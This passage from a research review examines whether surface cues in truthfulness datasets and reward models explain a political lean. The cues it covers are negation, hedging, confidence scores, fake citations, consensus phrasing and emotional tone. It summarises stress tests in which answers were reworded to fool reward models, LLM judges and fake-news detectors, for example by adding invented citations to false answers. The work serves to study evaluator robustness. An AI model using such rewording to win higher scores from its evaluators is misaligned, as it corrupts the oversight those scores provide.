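The 2024 experiment probably did not use these 790 pairs. Fulay's team flagged 201 TruthfulQA examples as political and described them as about 2 percent of the data. That implies around 10,000 pairs, so the team presumably combined each question's true and false reference answers in many ways. The same people wrote the answers in both sets, so negation should mark true answers in both. It could be a stronger or weaker cue in the larger set, where questions with many reference answers contribute more pairs. In the eleven pairs that Fulay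 and colleagues printed, two true answers contain a negation and no false ones do. This fits the pattern, but eleven pairs are far too few to show whether it holds across the larger set. Running the six-feature classifier on all 10,000 or so pairs would settle that.

### Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA and tested with the cues reversed

A model may not learn to rely on a cue just because it is present in the data. To test whether models do, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers about popular misconceptions with the usual cues reversed. The true answers were short, plain assertions, while the false ones were longer, opened with a negation and contained a hedge. One example in their instructions pairs the true answer "Knuckle cracking creates harmless gas bubbles in joint fluid" with the false answer "No, knuckle cracking does not typically pass without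 consequence to your joints."

They then trained truth classifiers on all 790 original pairs. In each classifier, a pretrained language model, left unchanged, converted text into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression classified the text from those numbers. The logistic regression is close to a reward model's final layer, although reward-model training usually changes the rest of the network too. For comparison, they used a second set of 131 pairs, which had ordinary factual questions and no instructions to shape the wording.

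| Classifier built on | Accuracy, ordinary wording | Accuracy, reversed cues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 64.9% | 34.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 64.1% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 64.1% | 63.4% |
| The six features only | 59.5% | 0.0% |

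Five of the nine language-model classifiers scored below 50 percent. With only 131 pairs, a score in the low or middle forties could be chance, but the two classifiers that scored 26.7 and 34.4 percent must have learned something that made them prefer the false answers. The models at the bottom of the table scored much higher, so training on TruthfulQA does not always produce a strong shortcut.

The test sentences are a weakness because it is hard to write a false statement that opens with "no" but still asserts the myth, and many of these are contorted. An automatic check flagged 40 of the 111 pairs because the false answer no longer made quite the same claim as its plain version. The team kept these pairs after checking by hand that the labels were right. Odd wording probably doesn't fully explain the results, though, because five of the nine classifiers did significantly better on the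 same sentences after training on a subset of TruthfulQA with weaker cues. The test also reverses negation, hedging and length together, so it cannot measure how much each contributed.

### When "no" is simply the right answer

Negation can be an artifact in TruthfulQA even when the answers containing it are correct. "Nothing" is the right answer to what happens when a black cat crosses your path, and Namjoo and colleagues concede that a dataset about myths ought to contain many denials. The problem is that the examples as a whole are lopsided. Gururangan and colleagues had made a related point about SNLI, where an artifact does not make any particular example wrong.

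For the political lean, the rule a reward model learns from the denials matters far more than whether the denials are appropriate. The model might learn that a negative answer is good when the question assumes a myth, a rule that would rarely apply to a political statement that does not answer a question. Or it might learn that negation is good in general, which would apply to political statements too. The reversed-cue test cannot distinguish these rules because its questions are also about myths, so either rule would favour an answer that starts with "no".

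Some of the negation in TruthfulQA's true answers comes from the scoring rule rather than the subject matter. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful for every question. If this phrase appears only among the true answers, a reward model can learn to reward "no" regardless of the question. The audit does not separate these non-answers from real denials, so it is unclear how many of the 195 true answers with "no" are non-answers.

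### HaluEval and other datasets for comparison

Namjoo and colleagues tested the same six features on thirteen other datasets and compared the results by AUC. For a truthfulness dataset, AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true text above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Dataset | AUC | Main cue |
|---|---|---|
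| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | Length: true answers are much shorter |
| MedHallu | 0.821 | Length, together with other features |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 | Negation in true answers |
| SNLI | 0.591 | Negation and length |
| FEVER | 0.578 | Negation in false claims |
| PIQA | 0.509 | Almost none |

HaluEval QA, a set of correct and made-up answers for testing whether models can detect fabrications, is the extreme case. Its true answers average 2.3 words and its false ones 11.2, and removing the features that measure length and word variety lowers the AUC to 0.544. Such flaws also spread when people reuse data. The newer benchmark HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and on those the six features reach 0.971. In TruthfulQA, the true answers are slightly longer than the false ones, 9.4 words to 8.6, so greater length can also mark true answers.

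FEVER's low figure is probably an underestimate, because the audit counts only fourteen basic negation words, such as "not" and "never", and misses "refused to", "failed to", "incapable of" and "only ever". The team tried a longer list with words like "incapable" and "fails", but only on TruthfulQA, where it made no difference.

The audit does not include SciQ, where the main cue is the odd wording that swapping a term can produce. None of the twenty statements in the ten printed pairs contains a negation word, but about half of the false ones read oddly. The other false statements are fluent, including the claim that a dendrite is the connection between a neuron and its target cell, so a preference for natural wording would not identify the true statement in every pair.

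### Opposite signs, same lean

The printed samples and the larger studies together show which way negation points in each of the four training sets:

| Dataset | True samples with negation | False samples with negation | Evidence from the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10, counting "refused to", "incapable of" and "only ever" | 83% of "did not" occurrences are in refuted claims |
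| Generated facts | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | None found |
| SciQ | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | None found |
| TruthfulQA | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 25% of true answers open with a negation, 6% of false ones |

The difference is large enough to matter in training. FEVER has at least 0.83/0.17 = 4.9 refuted claims with "did not" for every supported one, so a model should learn a negative weight for the phrase. In TruthfulQA, if true and false answers open with a negation independently of each other, exactly one answer does so in 28 percent of pairs, and in 84 percent of those pairs it is the true one. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a reward model with no other information would give an opening negation a weight of log(0.84/0.16), or about +1.65.

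The reward models trained on FEVER and TruthfulQA mostly leaned left, although opposite weights should have made the two groups lean in opposite directions, since every model scored the same political statements. Only one of the twelve combinations of dataset and model size leaned right, so at least five of the six models trained on FEVER or TruthfulQA leaned left, including at least two of the three trained on TruthfulQA.

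The hypothesis that models learn to treat negative wording as false, and therefore score right-leaning statements lower, fails on TruthfulQA and cannot explain the results on SciQ, which lacks a negation cue. A negation shortcut could still contribute to the lean on FEVER and the generated facts while something else outweighs it on TruthfulQA. A neural network might also treat the "nothing" of TruthfulQA and the "refused to" of FEVER as unrelated cues, in which case neither would necessarily affect how it scores political statements.

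Natural-sounding wording is hard to defend as a common cause for a similar reason. It favours the true statement in many SciQ pairs, but TruthfulQA includes its false answers because they sound plausible to a language model. To get 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues discarded candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. When they had models choose the reference answers to which the models gave the highest probability, none did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did worse than smaller ones, so predictable wording in TruthfulQA is, if anything, a sign that an answer is false.

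The printed samples suggest that false statements in several of the datasets may share a cue, sweeping wording. A shared cue would be a more convincing explanation than a different one for each dataset. FEVER's false claims include "has only ever been an author", and one of the generated falsehoods is that sound "can only be heard by humans". In TruthfulQA, "All Canadians are straight" is false, while the true answer puts the share at "probably 94-96%". A reward model that marked down absolute statements would do better on three of the four datasets. This is a guess from a few dozen examples, and the six-feature audit cannot test it because its features do not include words like "all", "only" and "everyone".

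## How evaluators score hedged, confident and vague wording

Reward models trained on human preferences usually score an answer lower when it includes a hedge (a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "probably") than when the same answer appears without one. Reward models that learned to distrust sweeping claims might also come to favour cautious ones. Nobody appears to have run this test on factual reward models, so we can only infer how they would score hedges from their training data.

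### A hedge in front of right and wrong answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general reasoning and factual questions with plausible wrong answers. They worded each answer both confidently ("The answer is …") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …").

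A lower score for the hedged version is not always a mistake. A direct right answer is more useful than a hesitant one, and a hesitant wrong answer does less harm than a confident one. So a hedge should cost a right answer something and gain a wrong answer something, but never enough to put the wrong answer ahead. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $h$ for a hedge, a reward model that is competent on the task should give

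$$r(C) \ge r(C_h) \ge r(I_h) \ge r(I)$$

In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the models reversed the last part of this ordering, usually scoring the direct wrong answer above the hedged one.

| Reward model | How often the hedged wrong answer beat the direct one (range over four datasets) | Drop in accuracy when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
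| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

The middle column shows only how consistent the penalty is. The two versions differ only in the hedge, so even a tiny penalty would make the direct version win every time. The last column is a better guide to the penalty's size, because there it competes with the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The average loss there is 22.6 percentage points. With the four datasets weighted equally, Skywork-Llama-8B falls from choosing the right answer about 73 percent of the time to about 46 percent, slightly worse than chance. The OpenAssistant model loses the least, but its accuracy was already close to chance.

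Skywork-Llama-8B penalized hedging in correct answers almost as often on questions it could not answer as on those it could, which makes the penalty harder to defend. Fein and colleagues separated the questions on which a model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those on which it did not. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the right answer in 93 to 100 percent of cases in the first group and 87 to 100 percent in the second.

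The exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on the questions with plausible wrong answers. It gave the direct version of the right answer the higher score 85 percent of the time when it could identify that answer, and 24 percent when it could not. A reward model can evidently learn to score the same hedge differently depending on the question. That is a problem for any calculation that gives hedging a fixed weight, including the simple linear one used for political lean.

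### Confidence scores attached to identical answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence as numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and added an instruction saying that each answer would include a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the answers. Their main test covered two models, a conventional reward model and a language model trained directly on preference pairs, whose word probabilities can be used as a reward.

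When two copies of an answer differed only in the attached confidence score, both models consistently chose the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one. When the team gave the worse answer a high score and the better answer a low one, the models picked the worse answer far more often than they had without the scores.

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so reward models are unlikely to have learned from direct examples to favour high stated confidence. They may have generalised from a preference for confident phrasing, or "Confidence: 9" may simply resemble a high rating of the answer. If the first explanation is right, it is modest evidence that a learned preference about wording can carry over to a form of text missing from the training data. The stylistic hypothesis requires such a preference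 to carry over to political statements in the same way.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, because some models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded which label a model preferred on the right answer and whether the model had ranked that answer first. A well-calibrated model would prefer "high" mainly when it had ranked the right answer first. The highest correlation between label and ranking was 0.35, and the OpenAssistant model's was zero.

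The bias seems to affect chatbots too. Leng and colleagues asked language models to rate their confidence in answers to common-sense questions, before and after training on preferences. The ratings were fairly spread out before the training but mostly high afterward.

### Where the penalty comes from

An obvious possible source of bias against hedging is the people who compare answers for preference datasets. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched the datasets behind the OpenAssistant model for hedges and for strengtheners, which are phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm sure". Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the chosen texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts, at 2.72 percent against 2.95. Raters seem to dislike expressions of doubt, but they don't seem to favor emphatic certainty either.

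Hedged texts are rejected only slightly more often than they are preferred. If hedges occur independently in the two texts of a pair, the hedged text is the rejected one in 53 percent of the pairs where only one side hedges. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that would justify a weight of about −0.12 on hedging. Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. The gap between plain and hedged openings is 5.9 points, nearly 50 times what the imbalance in the pairs alone would justify.

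Much of that gap probably comes from scoring unfinished replies, which rarely occur in training data. When the same model scored complete answers in the table above, the hedged version of a wrong answer still scored higher 27 to 39 percent of the time. That could not happen if every hedge lowered the score by almost six points. Even so, the model seems to favor direct wording more strongly than the raters do.

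This is apparently the same OpenAssistant model that scored left-leaning statements higher in the 2024 experiment. A penalty on hedging could have contributed to that result only if the right-leaning statements contained more hedging.

### Language-model judges

Language-model judges have a related weakness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedges and strengtheners to existing answers without changing whether they are correct. In the question-answering part, a judge receives a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot was right. The reference answer supplies the fact, so the judge doesn't need to recall it.

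The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Plain | With strengthener | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o lost 19 points and Llama-3-8B lost 47, while GPT-4-turbo gained two. Larger judges were generally steadier, but GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4-turbo, so a developer could not have predicted the size or even the direction of the effect from a judge's general ability. On wrong answers, hedging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.1 to 88.6 percent because it marked more answers wrong when they were hedged, whether or not they were correct.

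Human graders did not treat hedged answers as refusals, although some of the hedges are rather strong. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader might reasonably treat as declining to answer. On a sample of 100 answers, accuracy in the human grading was 87.3 percent without hedges and 87.0 percent with them.

Hedging can reverse a comparison between two chatbots. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6 percent of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut that rate to 22.8 percent.

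Those judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 question-and-answer pairs built from TruthfulQA and used a language model to make the wrong answer assertive ("It is definitively established that…") and the right one tentative ("It is possible that…"). With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99.0 percent of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent. The study doesn't report accuracy on the same pairs before rewording, so some of the errors may be unrelated to confident or tentative wording. The questions are also about well-known misconceptions, and tone is less likely to sway a judge that can already answer correctly.

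Like political opinions, job interview answers often have no single correct answer to grade against, so a study of how models grade them is relevant here. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models grade interview answers on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident version and a version with the same content but added phrases like "I think" and "it seems". The confident versions averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, about 20 percent lower. (The abstract's figure of 25.6 percent is roughly how much higher the confident average is.) The researchers also read the written reasons from six of the models and found complaints about missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the detail was the same.

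An interviewer might legitimately value confidence in a candidate, so not all of the gap is an error. But the study shows that the penalty remains when no answer is simply true or false. The ordering that Fein and colleagues proposed doesn't cover such cases, because hedging a claim like "Paid leave should be mandatory" doesn't make it more or less accurate.

### Vagueness and jargon

A text can be vague without containing any hedges. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is worded confidently but gives very little information. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness and jargon separately and found that reward models tended to favour both.

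The study used 100 questions for each feature. The jargon questions came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The vagueness set had 78 human-written questions about language technology and 22 similar generated ones, chosen on the reasoning that scientific questions call for specific answers. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version without the feature for comparison. In the jargon example, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the study used the majority judgment.

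The researchers then counted how often a reward model disagreed with that majority. Averaged over four models trained on the same preference data, the disagreement rate was slightly above 50 percent for vagueness and for jargon, so on these pairs the models matched people's majority choice slightly less often than random guessing would. The study's correlations of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's are averages over all five features, so they do not describe vagueness or jargon specifically.

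The training data partly explains why the models favor jargon. In pairs where only one answer contained it, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time, which would justify a weight of +0.18 in log-odds. Experts may have written better answers that also used technical terms. In the rewritten pairs, where the jargon adds nothing, people no longer preferred it, but the models still scored answers with jargon higher.

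Language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose the vague version much more often than people did. The researchers suggest that vague statements are penalised less in training because they are harder to prove false. This might matter for political text, where a promise of "a more sustainable future" is both vague and confident, so it would score higher for vagueness without being marked down for doubt. A word list that counted hedging and vagueness together as "imprecise language" would combine a feature that most preference-trained models penalise with one that they reward, and might show no effect.

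### The sign depends on the training data

A reward model need not score hedges low. In TruthfulQA, hedges are rare but more common in true answers than in false ones. At the rates Namjoo and colleagues measured, only about 6 percent of answer pairs would have a hedge in exactly one answer, but in nearly three-quarters of those, the hedged answer would be the true one. A reward model that learned from this alone would give a hedge a weight of about +1.0, compared with the −0.12 from the preference data. Hedges are rare enough that a model might well learn nothing from them, but any weight it did learn would be positive.

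Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, provide a rare measurement of how a reward model scores hedging before and after further training. They mainly study reward models that learn to prefer harmful advice, and they balanced the hedging in that training data. For a harmless comparison, they further trained Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five models that Fein's team tested, on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer labelled as chosen. The politer answers contained 37 percent more hedges, an average of 6.05 against 4.43. After this training, the correlation between the difference in score and the difference in hedges on 799 other pairs of advice rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

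The politer answers were also 29 percent longer, and 41 percent of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the others did. The model may therefore have learned about polite style in general, including hedging.

The correlation could also have risen because the score margins became less variable. Each test pair contained one harmful and one sound answer, and before the extra training the model scored the sound answer higher by a wide but variable margin. The standard deviation of that margin fell from 13.3 points to 2.3 after the training. Multiplying each correlation by its standard deviation roughly estimates how many points vary with hedging, which gives 0.9 before and 0.6 after. Hedging may therefore have become less important in raw points, even though it became more important relative to everything else in the score, which is what a standardised lean measures.

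The starting value of 0.07 is surprising for a model that almost always marks down "I'm not entirely sure". It means that scores rose very slightly with the number of hedges across the 799 test pairs, which cover advice on eight subjects from careers to sports. This may be partly because the pairs differ in many other ways, but the hedges are probably different too. "Usually" and "might" can make advice more accurate, while "I'm not entirely sure" admits ignorance. Political writers who hedge are more likely to say that a tax "may" discourage investment than to say they have no idea, so it would be unwise to apply the 22.6-point drop directly to political text.

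Hedging could thus raise the scores of political statements under one evaluator and lower the scores of the same statements under another. Suppose 30 percent of left-leaning statements contain a hedge, compared with 10 percent of right-leaning ones. A hedging weight of +1.0 would increase the left lean by 0.20, while a weight of −0.12 would reduce it by about 0.02. If right-leaning statements were hedged more often, both effects would reverse direction.

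Hedging is therefore unlikely to be a common cause of the leans found in 2024. The three ready-made preference models and at least two of the three models trained on TruthfulQA leaned left on the same political statements. If preference training teaches models to penalize hedges and TruthfulQA teaches them to reward hedges, hedging cannot have pushed both groups to the left. Vagueness is a somewhat more plausible cause. Preference-trained models tend to reward it, and FEVER's true claims are often vague, so a model trained on FEVER might learn to reward it as well. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and it would not explain a lean in models trained on SciQ, whose paired answers are nearly identical in wording.

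## How evaluators score cited authority, sentiment and loaded words

Hedging makes a claim sound less certain, while a citation or a phrase like "experts agree" makes it sound better supported. On factual questions, invented citations mislead even recent language-model judges far more than confident phrasing does. Most experiments on authority and tone use science questions, encyclopedia facts or chatbot answers, so their results may not hold for political statements. Only a study of named authors and the research on fake-news detectors use political text.

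### Invented citations

Yin and colleagues tested citations, as well as confident phrasing, on answers from TruthfulQA. A language model rewrote 500 false answers to include scholarly jargon and fake references, such as a 2025 study by a Dr. Smith at MIT, while the true answers stayed plain. The table shows how often each judge picked the true answer, with 50 percent as chance.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a warning about authority bias |
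|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The same judges picked the true answer more than 92 percent of the time in the confidence test, so most of their errors here probably come from the citations, the jargon or the extra length that both add, rather than from gaps in factual knowledge.

An evaluator can recognize that a citation is fake and still misjudge the answer. When Claude reviewed its own verdicts for bias, it typically noted that the reference was fabricated and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The review corrected 28 of its 106 errors, while a warning before the first verdict prevented 62.

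Those are all prompted judges. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models as well in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, using their benchmark JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash then added one feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, with instructions to change nothing else. The figures below are flip rates, the share of a model's originally correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting.

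| Model | Authority | Sentiment | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward models** | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 6.3% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 6.6% | 14.9% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 9.8% | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 11.7% | 9.3% | 20.6% |
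| GRM-Llama3-8B | 12.4% | 12.4% | 28.1% |
| **Judges** | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.2% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B | 62.5% | 51.4% | 68.4% |

Cited authority is a weak cue for these reward models. Its average flip rate is about 8 percent, compared with 18 percent for assertive phrasing and 36 percent for attractive formatting.

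Even the low figures partly reflect noise, because any rewriting will change some verdicts. Across the nine tests that apply to reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. GRM-Llama3-8B went from right to wrong on 552 pairs and from wrong to right on 220, an 11-point fall. The features affected GRM, but it is hard to be sure they had much effect on the Skywork model.

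The authority figures are also much lower than Yin's results would suggest. One reason may be that the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers again and kept only pairs on which it still agreed with the human choice. That removed 120 of the 500 authority pairs, presumably including some in which the fake citation had misled Gemini. The material also differs, since two chatbot answers can differ in completeness, clarity and much else, whereas a TruthfulQA pair comes down to one fact, which a citation seems to support directly.

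*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an older study, added fake citations to one answer in each of 150 pairs. It has a better check for noise because it also had each judge repeat its original comparison with nothing changed. ChatGPT kept its verdict 66.2 percent of the time after the fake citations were added and 90.6 percent on a plain repeat. For GPT-4o the figures were 78.7 and 92.5 percent. GPT-4-Turbo hardly reacted, with 84.6 and 85.6 percent. Fake web addresses had less influence than fake quotations or books.

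The supposed authority's rank also matters. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), language models answered questions in maths, law and medicine after seeing an answer that someone had endorsed. They deferred more as the endorser's rank rose from student to professor or from medical student to board-certified physician, even when the endorsed answer was wrong. Because the task was answering questions, the result is only indirect evidence about how the models would score a text.

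The references in the rewriting tests are all fake, so rewarding them is a mistake. None of these experiments measures the effect of a real reference, such as accurate guidance from the CDC, the US public health agency. A real reference might deserve a higher score.

### "It is widely acknowledged that"

The evidence closest to a factual reward model comes from De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They took claims from FEVER, one of the four datasets in the 2024 experiment, and from a related dataset. Llama 3.1 8B reworded each claim in five ways without adding facts. They then trained the same model on 15,000 of the claims to label each one as supported or refuted without seeing any evidence. The table shows the average probability that the trained model gave to "supported" for false claims.

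| Wording | Typical phrase | Probability of "supported" for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | "It is widely acknowledged that" | 0.618 |
| Emotional | "the legendary blues guitarist" | 0.592 |
| Authoritative | "According to a widely recognized authority" | 0.569 |
| Original | none | 0.529 |
| Prestige | "A renowned blues guitarist" | 0.495 |
| Sensationalist | "Blasting onto the music scene" | 0.431 |

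A claim of consensus raised the probability by 9 points and sensational wording lowered it by 10, each a change of roughly 0.4 in log-odds. The model's accuracy changed little with the wording, staying close to chance (51 to 57 percent) in every version. So the consensus phrase probably raised the scores of true claims too, as a pure preference for the wording would.

The training data should not have taught this preference, because both true and false claims appeared in all the wordings and "widely acknowledged" predicted almost nothing about the label. The model most likely picked up the association in earlier training. A model trained to judge truth may therefore carry over an old preference for a certain style, especially when it hasn't learned the facts. The stylistic hypothesis, however, assumes that a reward model will use a surface feature only if that feature predicts truth in the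 training data. The test used claims about musicians, films and places, and nobody has repeated it with political claims.

Other studies test consensus by adding a claim about majority opinion to the prompt, outside the answers, such as that 90 percent of people prefer the second answer. On JudgeBiasBench, this flipped 8.8 percent of o4-mini's correct verdicts, 19.5 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 43.6 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, Claude 3.5 kept its verdict 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent when the prompt was repeated without the claim. The size of the claimed majority made little difference. JudgeBiasBench doesn't apply this test to reward models because they score each answer separately.

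### The same political statement under different names

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used political text. Four language models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, including pandemic lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. The same four models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100 percent. Only the named source changed between ratings of the same statement, over ten conditions that included no source, "a person", a person from France, China or the US, and several AI models.

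When no source was named, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of writer and rater. Naming a person from China as the source lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6 points. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's fell by 5, which was not statistically significant.

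In one case, DeepSeek's agreement score for a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty was 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to hold the Chinese government's position. On the war in Gaza, by contrast, DeepSeek's agreement scores were slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese sources and slightly lower for those attributed to Americans.

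The effect of a speaker's nationality on the score depends on whether the opinion fits the views the model associates with that nationality, so a fixed bonus or penalty for each nationality can't describe it. If institutions affect scores in the same way, "according to the CDC" could raise the score of one political statement and lower that of another.

The experiment has a ceiling problem, since a score that starts at 95 percent can fall much further than it can rise. The ratings also measure agreement, not truth. The sources tested were nationalities and AI models, not "experts", government agencies or political parties.

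### Emotional tone

Emotional wording generally lowers an answer's score. Ye and colleagues rewrote answers to maths and science questions in an emotional tone and found that their six judges kept 65 to 80 percent of their verdicts, compared with at least 97 percent when they judged the unchanged answers again. The judges' accuracy typically fell when the better answer was made emotional and rose when the worse one was. A cheerful tone had the smallest effect and a fearful tone the largest.

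This makes the sentiment column from JudgeBiasBench harder to interpret. The benchmark puts the emotional language in the worse answer and counts only the verdicts that change in that answer's favour. A judge that penalises emotional writing would therefore get a very low flip rate, as would one that ignores tone. The rates of 5 to 15 percent for reward models show that few of them favour emotional language, but not how many penalise it.

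For political text, the best evidence comes from fake-news detectors. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. The articles came from two datasets, PolitiFact, which is mostly political, and GossipCop, which covers celebrities. Half of the test articles in each are real.

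The first test gave real articles a negative tone and fake ones a positive tone. On PolitiFact, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 81.3 to 59.8 for RoBERTa, which was trained on labelled articles, and from 72.7 to 67.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was only prompted. RoBERTa is also a much smaller and older model, so its larger drop may not mean that training on truth labels teaches a model to rely on tone.

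The researchers then gave all the articles the same tone and counted how often Llama's label changed. Those counts are enough to calculate how many articles it labeled real in each version.

| Version of the articles | PolitiFact: called real | GossipCop: called real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 73% |
| Neutral | 77% | 77% |
| Positive | 58% | 47% |
| Negative | 52% | 41% |

Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a bias towards treating neutral articles as real, but the totals suggest that the stronger effect is a bias against emotional ones. Compared with the originals, neutral rewriting barely changed the number of "real" verdicts. Emotional rewriting cut it sharply, though somewhat less for positive articles than for negative ones.

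So a positive tone is not an advantage in itself, at least for this model and in news articles. An evaluator like this would favour the left if right-leaning statements sounded angrier than left-leaning ones, but it would favour the right if left-leaning statements were enthusiastic and right-leaning ones were dry.

Some of the effect of negative rewriting may come from changed facts. An expert compared 30 of the rewritten PolitiFact articles with the originals. All ten neutral versions kept their facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. The PolitiFact test set is also small, with 90 articles.

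### News articles restyled as CNN or the National Enquirer

Like factual reward models, detectors of this kind are trained on true and false texts. The real articles in their training data come largely from reputable outlets and the fake ones from unreliable outlets, so house style predicts the label.

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested what happens when the cue points the wrong way. A language model rewrote real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN. They tried this on 13 detectors and three datasets. LUN, like PolitiFact, is mainly political, and its "fake" class combines satire, hoaxes and propaganda. These are the F1 scores before and after the restyling for one trained detector and two prompted language models:

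| Detector | PolitiFact | LUN | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained) | 87.4 → 76.2 | 82.1 → 52.5 | 74.1 → 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (prompted) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 80.0 → 59.6 | 56.3 → 39.6 |
| Llama 2 13B (prompted) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 71.0 → 32.6 | 53.5 → 25.8 |

All 13 detectors lost accuracy on all three datasets. RoBERTa, which lost 30 points on LUN, clearly learned a stylistic shortcut from truth labels and applied it to political text. But most of the prompted models lost even more accuracy without any training on these articles, so a preference for the style of reputable news does not depend on such labels. These models date from 2019 to 2023, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

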